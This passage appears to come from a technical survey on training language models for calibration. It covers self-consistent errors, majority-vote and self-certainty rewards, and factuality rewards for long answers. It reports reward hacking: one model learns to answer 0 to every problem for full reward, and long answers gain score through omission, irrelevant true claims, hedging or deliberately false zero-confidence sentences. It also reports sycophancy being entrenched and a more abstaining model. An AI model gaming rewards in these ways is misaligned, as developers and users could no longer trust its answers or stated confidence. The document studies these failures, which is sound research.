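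In a follow-up outside the registered plan, Cacioli put the other 893 questions back, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control run with the same targets shuffled among the questions reached only 0.501, so the gain came from matching confidence to questions, not from practice with the format.

The rescued model used only two confidence values, though. It stated 95% on about half of its answers, of which 77% were right, and 5% on the rest, of which 22% were right. That gives an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was 49.7%, almost the same as in the failed run, so the added wrong answers probably didn't cause the loss.

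The rescue depended on the answer key. On 729 of the 2,000 questions, all ten samples were wrong, so the target was 5%. A target based only on agreement would have been 95% wherever all ten wrong answers matched.

### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such cases self-consistent errors. They take the model's most likely answer and sample 15 more with moderate randomness. If the first answer is wrong and all 16 mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent.

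They counted these errors in Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

Tan, Sun and colleagues then tested how well several detectors separate wrong answers from right ones on two datasets, with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

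| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy often does worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors because their entropy is close to zero by definition, while right answers sometimes vary. The probes do better, but they are trained on answers already marked right or wrong. A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

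How common these errors are depends on the questions and on the definition of agreement. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 TriviaQA questions and drew three more samples per question. All three samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other model's eight.

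Agreement among a model's answers can be a less reliable sign of correctness on hard multiple-choice questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a finding that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond when more than 80% of its answers to a question agreed. Some of that agreement came from the position of the options, since shuffling them lowered the accuracy of the majority answer.

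Semantic entropy also works poorly on common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an average semantic entropy of 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones. The wrong answers varied almost as little as the right ones, and entropy separated the two with an AUROC of 0.58, where chance is 0.5.

Reasoning before answering also makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. On the MATH-500 problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning on. It rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, but agreement between answers was less useful for catching those that remained.

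Training on semantic entropy teaches the model to be confident in these errors. Their entropy is below any threshold, so the method of Tjandra and colleagues trains the model to repeat the wrong answer. A better scoring rule or training algorithm wouldn't help, because the labels for these errors are wrong.

Token probabilities can also miss wrong answers that the model gives confidently. Asaria and colleagues report that their signal missed such answers on 36% of questions. That figure must come from a laxer threshold than the one in their main comparison, where the model answered at most about 7% of all questions incorrectly.

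### What agreement can still do

Measuring agreement requires only extra samples, and agreement usually carries information about whether an answer is correct. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds that agreement tracks accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset. The method trains confidence on yes-or-no observations of whether another sample matches the first answer. It pools these observations over many questions, so no single question needs many samples.

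The signal is far from perfect. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 when they used agreement as confidence. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, agreement among three extra samples had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79, while the models' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors, but they suggest that some models' stated confidence already predicts correctness better than agreement among a few samples does.

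A small answer key can correct part of the problem. If a developer checks a few hundred unanimous answers and finds that 85% are right, the training target for such answers can be 85% instead of 100%. That would fix the average confidence, but the model would still state 85% for both right answers and self-consistent errors.

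## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Tjandra and colleagues used agreement among a model's answers to decide when it should abstain. A developer can also use agreement as the reward. Training then changes the answers themselves, and the model gets a higher reward when its answers agree more often, whether or not they are right.

Developers mostly use such rewards to improve reasoning on questions without an answer key, and rarely to improve calibration. But the rewards affect calibration because they train away the disagreement among a model's answers, which is what semantic entropy measures.

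### Three rewards without an answer key

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes the three common versions of this reward. In one, the majority-vote reward, the model samples several responses, and each earns 1 if it gives the most frequent answer and 0 otherwise. If five of eight responses answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9, the five that answered 12 earn the reward even if the right answer is 15. The best-known method of this kind is Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), from 2025.

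The other two rewards are based on how sure the model was of each token it wrote, not on its final answer. RENT rewards low entropy, which means the model put most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. Intuitor rewards high "self-certainty", which compares the model's probabilities for the next token with an even spread over all possible tokens. It is the KL divergence of the even spread from the model's probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the response.

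With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the two rewards would score a single step like this:

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy reward | Self-certainty reward |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | −0.94 | 0.43 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | −0.17 | 2.08 |

The entropy reward can't exceed 0, but self-certainty has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero. Both rewards favour predictable text. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with them, the responses became excessively long.

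### When the favoured answer is wrong

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability $p$. It samples an odd number of responses, of which a fraction $f$ are right. If the right answers are in the majority, the average reward is $f$, so each right answer has an advantage of $1-f$. The average policy gradient with respect to the log-odds of the right answer is then $f(1-f)$. If the wrong answers are in the majority, it is $-f(1-f)$.

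With three samples, a mixed group has either two right answers or one, and $f(1-f)$ is 2/9 in both cases. The first kind of group has probability $3p^2(1-p)$ and the second $3p(1-p)^2$, so the average push is

$$\tfrac{2}{9}\left[3p^2(1-p) - 3p(1-p)^2\right] = \tfrac{2}{3}\,p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. Yang and colleagues prove that the same holds for any odd group size of three or more, even with GRPO's division. A majority vote therefore pushes the model towards whichever answer it is already more likely to give, whereas an answer key would push it towards the right answer in every mixed group.

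| Chance of the right answer | Chance that the majority of three is right | Average push on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | +0.064 |
| 60% | 64.8% | +0.032 |
| 40% | 35.2% | −0.032 |
| 20% | 10.4% | −0.064 |

If the model starts out answering a question correctly 60% of the time, its accuracy on that question therefore drifts towards 100%. If it starts at 40%, its accuracy drifts towards 0%. Its average accuracy on the two questions is 50% both before and after training, but its answers, which varied at first, no longer vary on either question.

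If a model starts out giving the right answer 40% of the time, majority-vote training works against that answer only if a single wrong answer is more common. If three different wrong answers have a 20% chance each, the right answer is the most frequent, and training favours it. Majority-vote training therefore does the most damage where the model already tends to repeat one particular mistake.

### Which answer locks in

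The table gives averages, but sampling is random, so a few groups early in training can by chance make the initially less likely answer the more likely one. The reward then favours that answer. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability that this happens.

Under their law, the runner-up beats the leading answer if a normally distributed noise term exceeds the initial gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. The runner-up wins 16% of the time if the gap is one standard deviation of the noise, and 2% of the time if it is two. Smaller training steps reduce the noise, which makes the answer that starts ahead more likely to win.

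In a real network the answers share parameters, which changes each leading answer's odds of winning. Lowering the probability of an unpopular answer also lowers the probability of whichever leading answer is more closely linked to it. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training and used them to simulate the training.

They tested the predictions on three models, each with 500 multiple-choice questions, and trained until one option reached 95% probability. The simulation was better at predicting whether the initial leader would win than a logistic model fitted to the actual outcomes, with Brier scores lower by 0.057 to 0.084. Lock-in also appears to be permanent. They kept training on 1,792 questions that had already settled, and no answer changed.

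These results cover models that answer with a single token and are trained without a KL penalty or clipping. Long reasoning gives a model more chances to reach a new answer, so the law may not hold in the same form there.

### Answering 0 to every question

In the cases so far, the model has settled on a separate answer to each question, but it would earn just as high a reward by giving the same answer to all of them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

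Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, then observed this in a real run. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. In one response they print from step 846, the model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. In another from the same step, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answers 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other responses to those problems also had the final answer 0.

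The vote depends only on the final answer, which would explain why the reasoning survived. The KL penalty was also too weak to prevent the change. Its weight was 0.001, so if the original model had a 1% chance of writing 0 after the same reasoning, always writing 0 would add a penalty of at most about 0.005 points. The reward itself favoured the wrong behaviour, so a better training algorithm would only have learned it sooner.

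In the same experiments, only a version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematics training made lasting gains under the majority-vote reward. Llama-3.2-3B's reward on mathematics rose while its test accuracy fell. Training with the self-certainty reward did worse and eventually collapsed in every setting tested.

Earlier work had found similar collapses. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, expected majority-vote training to help as long as the vote was more accurate than a single response. This condition suggests that progress must stop once all responses agree, because the vote is then no more accurate than any one of them. Rahman and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that prolonged training leads to reward hacking and collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the accuracy of the vote fell sharply on three Qwen models trained on mathematics.

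He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, conclude that rewards based only on a model's own signals are limited by how well its confidence already matches correctness. They still find such rewards useful for brief training on small datasets. They also propose using the training step at which a model collapses to measure how good it was to begin with, and so how much it could gain from reinforcement learning.

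### Why wrong votes can still teach the right lesson

Majority-vote training often works better than this suggests. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 samples on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only made the model's most common answer to each question more common, the vote could hardly have improved. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training on some questions must improve the model's answers to others.

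Each update adds up the contributions of a whole batch of questions. Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output, so a wrong label has little effect on the output for its own question. The harm from wrong labels depends on whether they push the model in a common direction. The sum of contributions that share a direction grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the sum of unrelated ones grows only with the square root of that number. Going from 16 questions to 256 makes the shared part 16 times as large and the unrelated part only 4 times as large. If training on right labels builds common skills and each wrong label pushes the model in a different direction, the errors mostly cancel out.

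The measurements support this. On five models, the expected majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the update from correct labels, within measurement error. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

They also corrupted correct labels. Randomly flipping about 20% of them left the direction of the update unchanged. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length, the cosine between the corrupted and correct updates fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. When they flipped 31% by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

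The training runs were less favourable to the vote. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 after 20 steps:

| Labels | Gain in single-answer accuracy | Accuracy of the 64-sample vote |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 74.7% |
| Majority vote | +23.7 points | 77.2% |
| Answer key | +26.2 points | 84.5% |

Training on the model's own majority vote produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy that training on the answer key did, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy. The model mostly learned to give, on the first try, the answer it would have voted for anyway. Training also corrected some wrong votes. Of 66 hard problems on which the majority was wrong before training, 13 had a correct majority afterwards, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

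This account is compatible with the collapses. A habit of answering 0 is an error that all questions share, so it doesn't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues expect problems when misconceptions are widespread, or when training repeats the same questions until errors on them accumulate. Hwang and colleagues repeated questions in this way, while Wilson and colleagues ran only 20 steps, far fewer than the 500 before Rahman and colleagues' model collapsed. There is evidence for brief training on varied questions, but little about long runs.

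### What is left of the warning

Majority-vote training rewards a model that is guessing for making the same guess every time, so its samples no longer give the guessing away.

In the example with two questions, the favoured answer starts with 60% of the votes on each and is right on only one. A developer who used the share of votes as confidence would overstate accuracy by 10 points. After training, the favoured answer gets all the votes on each question and is still right on only one, so the overstatement grows to 50 points.

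Wilson and colleagues come closest to measuring this in a real model. The majority-vote reward is the share of responses that agree with the vote, so its excess over accuracy shows how overconfident such a developer would be. Over 20 steps of training on this reward, the excess grew from 9 to 15 points. In the run with correct labels, it stayed at 9 to 10 points, although that model also came to agree with itself more. The harm therefore comes from training without correct labels, not from greater agreement itself.

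The other studies give only indirect evidence that semantic entropy becomes less useful for detecting wrong answers. Hwang and colleagues stopped each run when one option reached 95%, so by then the samples would nearly always agree, whether the answer was right or wrong. In each of Rahman and colleagues' two examples, all the responses agreed on a wrong answer, which would give a semantic entropy of zero. A direct test would compare how well semantic entropy separates right from wrong answers before and after majority-vote training.

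A developer without an answer key could still notice a model that answers 0 to everything, because unrelated questions would get the same answer. A model that consistently gives each question its own wrong answer is much harder to notice, because its reward is high and its responses look normal.

### Taking the votes from elsewhere

Several defences stop the model from being the only judge of its own answers. *Co-rewarding* bases the reward on rephrased versions of each question, so the model is less likely to be rewarded for a mistake that depends on the wording. Its voting accuracy stayed stable on the three Qwen models where ordinary voting collapsed.

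Yang and colleagues train two models together and reward each for matching the other's majority answer. When there are two possible answers and the learning rates are equal, both models learn the right answer if their starting chances of being right add up to more than 100%. A model that starts at 40% would learn the wrong answer alone, but with a partner at 70% it learns the right one. A weaker partner can also mislead a model that would have learned the right answer alone, which they don't emphasise. If a model at 60% is paired with one at 30%, both learn the wrong answer.

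The pairing helped in practice. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 50.4% on seven benchmarks before training and 54.9% after TTRL. It reached 58.3% when paired with a Llama model, with one of the two trained on rephrased questions. This was slightly above the 57.9% it got from training with an answer key. Models from different families make fewer of the same mistakes. Before training, exactly one model in a cross-family pair was right on about 30% of problems, compared with 19% to 25% for same-family pairs. After training, the paired models' votes still differed on about 40% of questions, so comparing them could help detect errors that neither model's own samples reveal.

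Zhang, Yao and colleagues' method, CoVo, rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. At each step of a response, it checks to which of the sampled final answers the model assigns the highest probability. It gives a higher reward if the response's own answer becomes the most likely early and stays so consistently. Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.2% on mathematics with CoVo, compared with 51.8% with GRPO and an answer key. A response that reasons towards 68.4 and then answers 0 should get a low reward. But CoVo compares only answers that appear among the samples, so if every response answers 0, it has no other answer to compare with 0. CoVo adds a bonus for exploring unlikely reasoning, partly to stop the samples from becoming so uniform.

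A better starting model also helps. Rahman and colleagues trained the Llama-3.2-3B base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning. Majority-vote training improved the resulting model substantially, but not when they left out the worked reasoning.

### Is consistency worth training for?

Agreement between repeated answers to one question is a narrow form of consistency. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* for training models to be consistent across related questions. Damani and Puri, who also worked on RLCR, are co-authors.

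Pres and colleagues' main argument is that ordinary training scores each response separately, but some faults are visible only when responses are compared. If a model changes its answer to a factual question because the user has stated an opinion, each answer may look reasonable on its own. A consistency score can penalise the change even when the right answer is unknown. Similarly, a model that accepts a new fact should reject statements that contradict it. Pres and colleagues add that checking whether two responses are consistent is usually easier than writing a correct response, so models can do much of the checking.

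They concede that a model can score well on consistency in useless ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore advise against training on consistency alone, and recommend combining it with ordinary rewards or limiting how far the model can drift.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what consistency training does to models that already behave badly. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 models, each with one of four faults. They then applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs and measured whether the fault became more or less common. Five methods fine-tune the model on its own selected or revised outputs. The other two, ACT and BCT, train it to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue. ACT matches internal activations, and BCT matches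 outputs.

| Fault | Share of runs that reduced it | Average change, ACT | Average change, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Reliance on an accidental cue | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies and strengthens behaviour that is stable. Their reward-hacking models used many different tricks, while the models that agreed with users did so in nearly the same words each time. Majority voting similarly weakens scattered errors and strengthens repeated ones, though none of the seven methods was majority-vote reinforcement learning.

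In a control run, fine-tuning models on a single output of their own, with no selection, also reduced reward hacking, by 7.1 points on average. At least part of the improvement therefore came from training on self-generated text and not from consistency. The same control barely changed agreement with users (−0.7 points), whereas having the model revise its own answers raised it by 7.8 points. The selection or revision therefore does seem to cause the harmful increase in agreement.

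The harm also depends on the starting model. These models already agreed with users' wrong answers before consistency training, so they often had no honest answer to be consistent with. Consistency training increased this agreement by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. The result is therefore a weaker objection to using consistency training on a model that mostly behaves well.

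Pres and colleagues describe calibration as consistency between a model's stated confidence and its success rate over repeated attempts. They note that measuring the success rate requires an outside source of truth, and they don't claim that consistency can replace an answer key for calibration.

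## Long answers: hedging, omission and confidence for each claim

The training methods so far grade one short answer to each question. A biography or a medical explanation may make twenty claims, some true and some false, and no answer key lists everything it should contain. A model can then raise its score by leaving out doubtful claims, adding true but useless ones, or writing "may" and "possibly" throughout.

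### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Programs that score long answers usually split the text into short factual claims and search for evidence on each. A language model then checks whether the evidence supports the claim. VeriScore, a common tool of this kind, searches the web. The simplest reward is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

If the score is the share of claims that are true, an answer with three claims, all true, scores 100%. An answer with 20 claims, 18 of them true, scores 90%, although it gives the reader six times as many true claims. Adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of being true is higher than the current share. A model at 90% therefore lowers its expected score by adding a claim that has an 85% chance of being true.

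An all-or-nothing reward, given only if every claim is true, favours short answers even more. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, a three-claim answer earns the reward 86% of the time and a twenty-claim answer 36% of the time.

### A factuality reward and its repairs

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation. Their reward is

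$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu w,$$

where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number with support. The last term has $w = 1$ if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise.

The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also reverses the ranking in the example above. The three-claim answer now scores 3/4 = 0.75 and the twenty-claim answer 18/21 = 0.86. This stops only very short answers from scoring higher, since an answer with ten claims, all true, would still beat the twenty-claim answer with 10/11 = 0.91.

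The other two terms are meant to counter gaming. Chen and colleagues report that a pure factuality reward led to shorter, less detailed answers, and that when they also rewarded detail, the model could still give irrelevant answers. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

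They then trained the model with different combinations of the terms. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward | Share supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
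| Support and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest share of supported claims had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues read its answers and found that it had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The preference term fixed most of this and lowered the share of supported claims by less than two points. Their main model uses the preference term but not the detail term.

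Rewarding support alone didn't shorten the answers in this comparison, perhaps because of the extra 1. The answers did get shorter in the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, where imitating the best-supported of ten responses cut the model's supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reran this method with a tenth of the training steps, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The share of claims that were supported rose by one to three percentage points, and the number of supported claims fell. The reward stayed flat, so the result is weak evidence about a full run. They also trained one base model with each of five methods, including this one, and none clearly improved on the base model.

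They found that true but irrelevant claims raise Chen and colleagues' reward, and that 36% of the trained model's biographies contain such claims. This shows that the reward can be gamed, but not that training taught the model to do it. By their counts, the untrained model wrote about 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims per biography and the trained one about 1.1. On general instructions, the figures were 4.0 and 4.4. (When two of the researchers checked the checker, about a third of the claims it had rejected turned out to have support, so leaving out true but obscure facts can also pay.)

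### Answers that leave things out

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of omission. The study tested the all-or-nothing reward on two models. To measure what an answer left out, it used a checklist for each question, written by language models. Required points count for 80% of the score and optional points for 20%.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported answers | Checklist score | Claims | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: fully supported answers | Checklist score | Claims |
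|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 21% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 51% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| Support, detail and preference | 31% | 0.42 | 19.9 | 50% | 0.22 | 8.9 |
| Checklist only | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 15% | 0.53 | 34.5 |
| Support, checklist and preference | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 38% | 0.46 | 17.8 |

With the support reward alone, both models made fewer unsupported claims, partly by leaving out information the reader needed. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank within a few steps, so Wang and colleagues gave very short answers a fixed penalty. The omissions happened even with this penalty.

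The third row adapts Chen and colleagues' reward. Its detail term counts supported sentences whether or not the question calls for them, and on the DeepSeek model it hardly helped. A reward for the checklist alone led to long answers that were rarely free of unsupported claims.

The last row gives 50% of the weight to full support, 40% to the checklist and 10% to the judge's preference. Suppose again that each claim has a 95% chance of being true. Before the preference term, a twenty-claim answer that covers every required point but no optional ones scores 0.50 on average, and a three-claim answer that covers a fifth of the required points scores 0.49. These weights remove the incentive to say less, but only by a narrow margin, and a less accurate model would still score higher by being brief.

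*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a reward for medical training that groups repeated claims, so that restating a fact earns nothing extra, and weights each group by its importance to the answer. It also scales the penalty for false claims by how well the response does the medical task.

### A number after every sentence

A model could keep its doubtful claims and mark them as doubtful. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. If $q_i$ is that number divided by 10, and $f_i$ is a fact-checker's score for the sentence between 0 and 1, the main part of the reward is the average over sentences of the log score

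$$f_i \ln q_i + (1-f_i)\ln(1-q_i).$$

A model that hedges every claim does badly under this score if it could have been more specific. Suppose an answer has ten claims, five with a 90% chance of being true and five with a 50% chance.

| Confidence stated | Average log score |
|---|---|
| 99% on every claim | −1.39 |
| 40% on every claim | −0.79 |
| 70% on every claim | −0.61 |
| 90% on the likelier five, 50% on the others | −0.51 |

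Under a proper score, where higher is better, giving every claim 40% confidence scores worse than giving every claim the average accuracy, and lowering confidence only on the doubtful claims scores best. But an overconfident model gains far more by lowering all its numbers to 70% than by then learning which claims are doubtful. A proper score may therefore also produce blanket hedging early in training.

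Zhang and colleagues also tested whether sentences with higher stated confidence were more factual. They gave Llama-3-8B fixed texts and had it rate its confidence in each sentence. The table shows the correlation between the sentences' rankings by confidence and by factuality.

| Training | ECE, web topics | Correlation | ECE, biographies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
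| Imitation | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| Imitation, then preference pairs | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

On web topics, the fall in ECE from 0.152 to 0.025 overstates the gain, because imitation had first made ECE worse. Imitation produced most of the improvement in ranking, while reinforcement learning mainly corrected the level of confidence. When the GRPO-trained model wrote its own text, its ECE was 0.082 on web topics and 0.111 on biographies.

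A model can game LoVeC's reward by writing obviously false sentences and giving them 0 confidence. Tan and colleagues group LoVeC with the methods that treat accuracy as secondary, and its published code adds only a small bonus for a true sentence. An obviously false sentence with 0 confidence scores 31.6 points under that code, while a sentence with a 70% chance of being true and a stated confidence of 7 scores 28.6 on average. A sentence needs at least about a 95% chance of being true to score higher on average than the deliberate falsehood.

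The models don't seem to have used it. The GRPO-trained model's answers averaged 131 words, with a factuality score of 0.73, compared with 134 words and 0.72 before training. If the model had switched to safe, vague statements, factuality would probably have risen more. A high starting confidence may have protected the model, as on BigMath. At a confidence of 9, a true sentence earns 32.4 points and a false one 17.2, so the early updates favour true sentences.

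The preference-pair version closes the loophole. It uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the better response in each pair more likely. Both responses contain the same sentences and differ only in their confidence numbers, so training doesn't reward changing the claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives another reason to use such pairs. When GRPO compares several long responses, their claims differ, and those differences affect the reward more than calibration does.

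### Rewarding what a reader concludes

Prose is awkward to read with a confidence number after every sentence. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead let the model express doubt in its own words and scored the conclusions a reader drew from the text. They turned a trivia question into a request for a paragraph on its topic. A model standing in for the reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

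When the correct answer is Alt-J and the model writes "I'm 90% sure it was Alt-J", a reader who adopts that probability gets a log score of −0.11. If the model only lists Alt-J among several possibilities and the reader gives it 30%, the score is −1.20. Blanket hedging therefore lowers the model's reward whenever the model could have told the reader more.

This design also removes the incentive to fail on purpose. The reader forecasts the answer to a question that someone else set, so a deliberately wrong paragraph can only lower the probability the reader gives to the correct answer.

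Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way and compared it with a version trained only to include the correct answer. Both human and simulated readers made forecasts with much lower ECE and at least equal accuracy when they used the calibrated model's paragraphs. The calibrated model's confidence levels covered a wide range instead of staying near one average level.

The model also wrote calibrated biographies, a task it hadn't trained on, but some of its accuracy came from being less precise. Even before reinforcement learning, the confidence-writing model got a larger share of its claims right than the factuality-trained model did, which Band and colleagues attribute to its vaguer claims. In their example, on the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, the factuality-trained model gives five specific years and the calibrated model gives none. The reward covered only the trivia question, so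 the model had little incentive to be precise about anything else.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a simpler reader that accepts or rejects an answer according to how confident it sounds. They sampled ten responses to each trivia question, removed the answers from the text so that the listener model couldn't judge them directly, and trained with DPO on this ranking:

1. right and accepted, tied with wrong and rejected
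2. right and rejected
3. wrong and accepted

The tie ranks an unconvincing wrong answer as high as a convincing right one, which is also the flaw of using the Brier score alone. The ranking also favours caution. At a 50% chance of being right, a response that sounds unsure ranks first if wrong and second if right, while one that sounds sure ranks first if right and third if wrong.

Mistral-7B became more cautious. It abstained on 25% of trivia questions, up from 1%, although the training data contained no abstentions. On TruthfulQA, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55 and its informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered stayed about the same, so there is no sign that it learned to answer wrongly on purpose.

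The trained model didn't hedge everything. Five human annotators judged about 80 answers from each version, leaving out questions they could answer themselves. They accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained model and 32 from the untrained one, but almost the same number of right answers (30 and 31). If the trained model had hedged everything, they would have rejected more of its right answers too. On some questions it sounded more certain than before training. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December, gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason, and stated 100% confidence.

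### Telling informative hedges from strategic ones

A hedge is informative if the claim it marks is more likely to be false than claims without a hedge. It is strategic if the model adds it because hedged text earns more reward, regardless of which claims are false. Both kinds can use the same words, so telling them apart requires checking the claims and comparing how often the model hedges false ones and true ones.

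Suppose an answer has twenty claims, five of them false, and the model hedges four. If all four hedges fall on false claims, the model has hedged 80% of the false claims and none of the true ones. If one falls on a false claim and three on true ones, it has hedged 20% of each group, so a hedged claim is no more likely to be false than an unhedged one.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, made this comparison for short answers from five open models, without asking the models to express uncertainty. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging therefore distinguished wrong answers from right ones only weakly (AUROC 0.56), because three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

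The strength of a hedge can also indicate how likely an answer is to be right. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen model was right 80% of the time when it wrote that it was confident, 42% when it wrote "I believe" or "likely", and 28% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". Two thirds of its answers contained no such phrase.

Misplaced hedges can make people less likely to accept correct information. In a human study, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 87% of a set of correct messages when they had no hedges, but only 49% when the system had wrongly hedged them.

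Whether training encourages strategic hedging depends on how the grader treats a hedged claim. Suppose a lenient grader accepts "she may have been born in Dublin" because nothing rules it out. An answer with 18 true claims and 2 false ones scores 90% without hedges and 100% with a "may" in every claim. Hedging only the 2 false claims also scores 100%, but the model would have to know which ones are false. A grader that ignores the "may" removes this incentive, but gives the model no credit for a useful warning.

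*CoRe* (2026) describes a model that learned to hedge for reward. The model was trained to rewrite search queries, and it began adding clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant. The relevance model that scored the rewrites gave higher scores for the additional keywords, and the researchers could trace this extra reward directly. The test on false claims doesn't apply here because the hedges covered several possible meanings and didn't express doubt about a claim.

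Chen, Wang and their colleagues document two kinds of gaming in long answers, irrelevance and omission. To show that a model hedges strategically, a study would have to find that hedging increased during training without the added hedges being concentrated on false claims.

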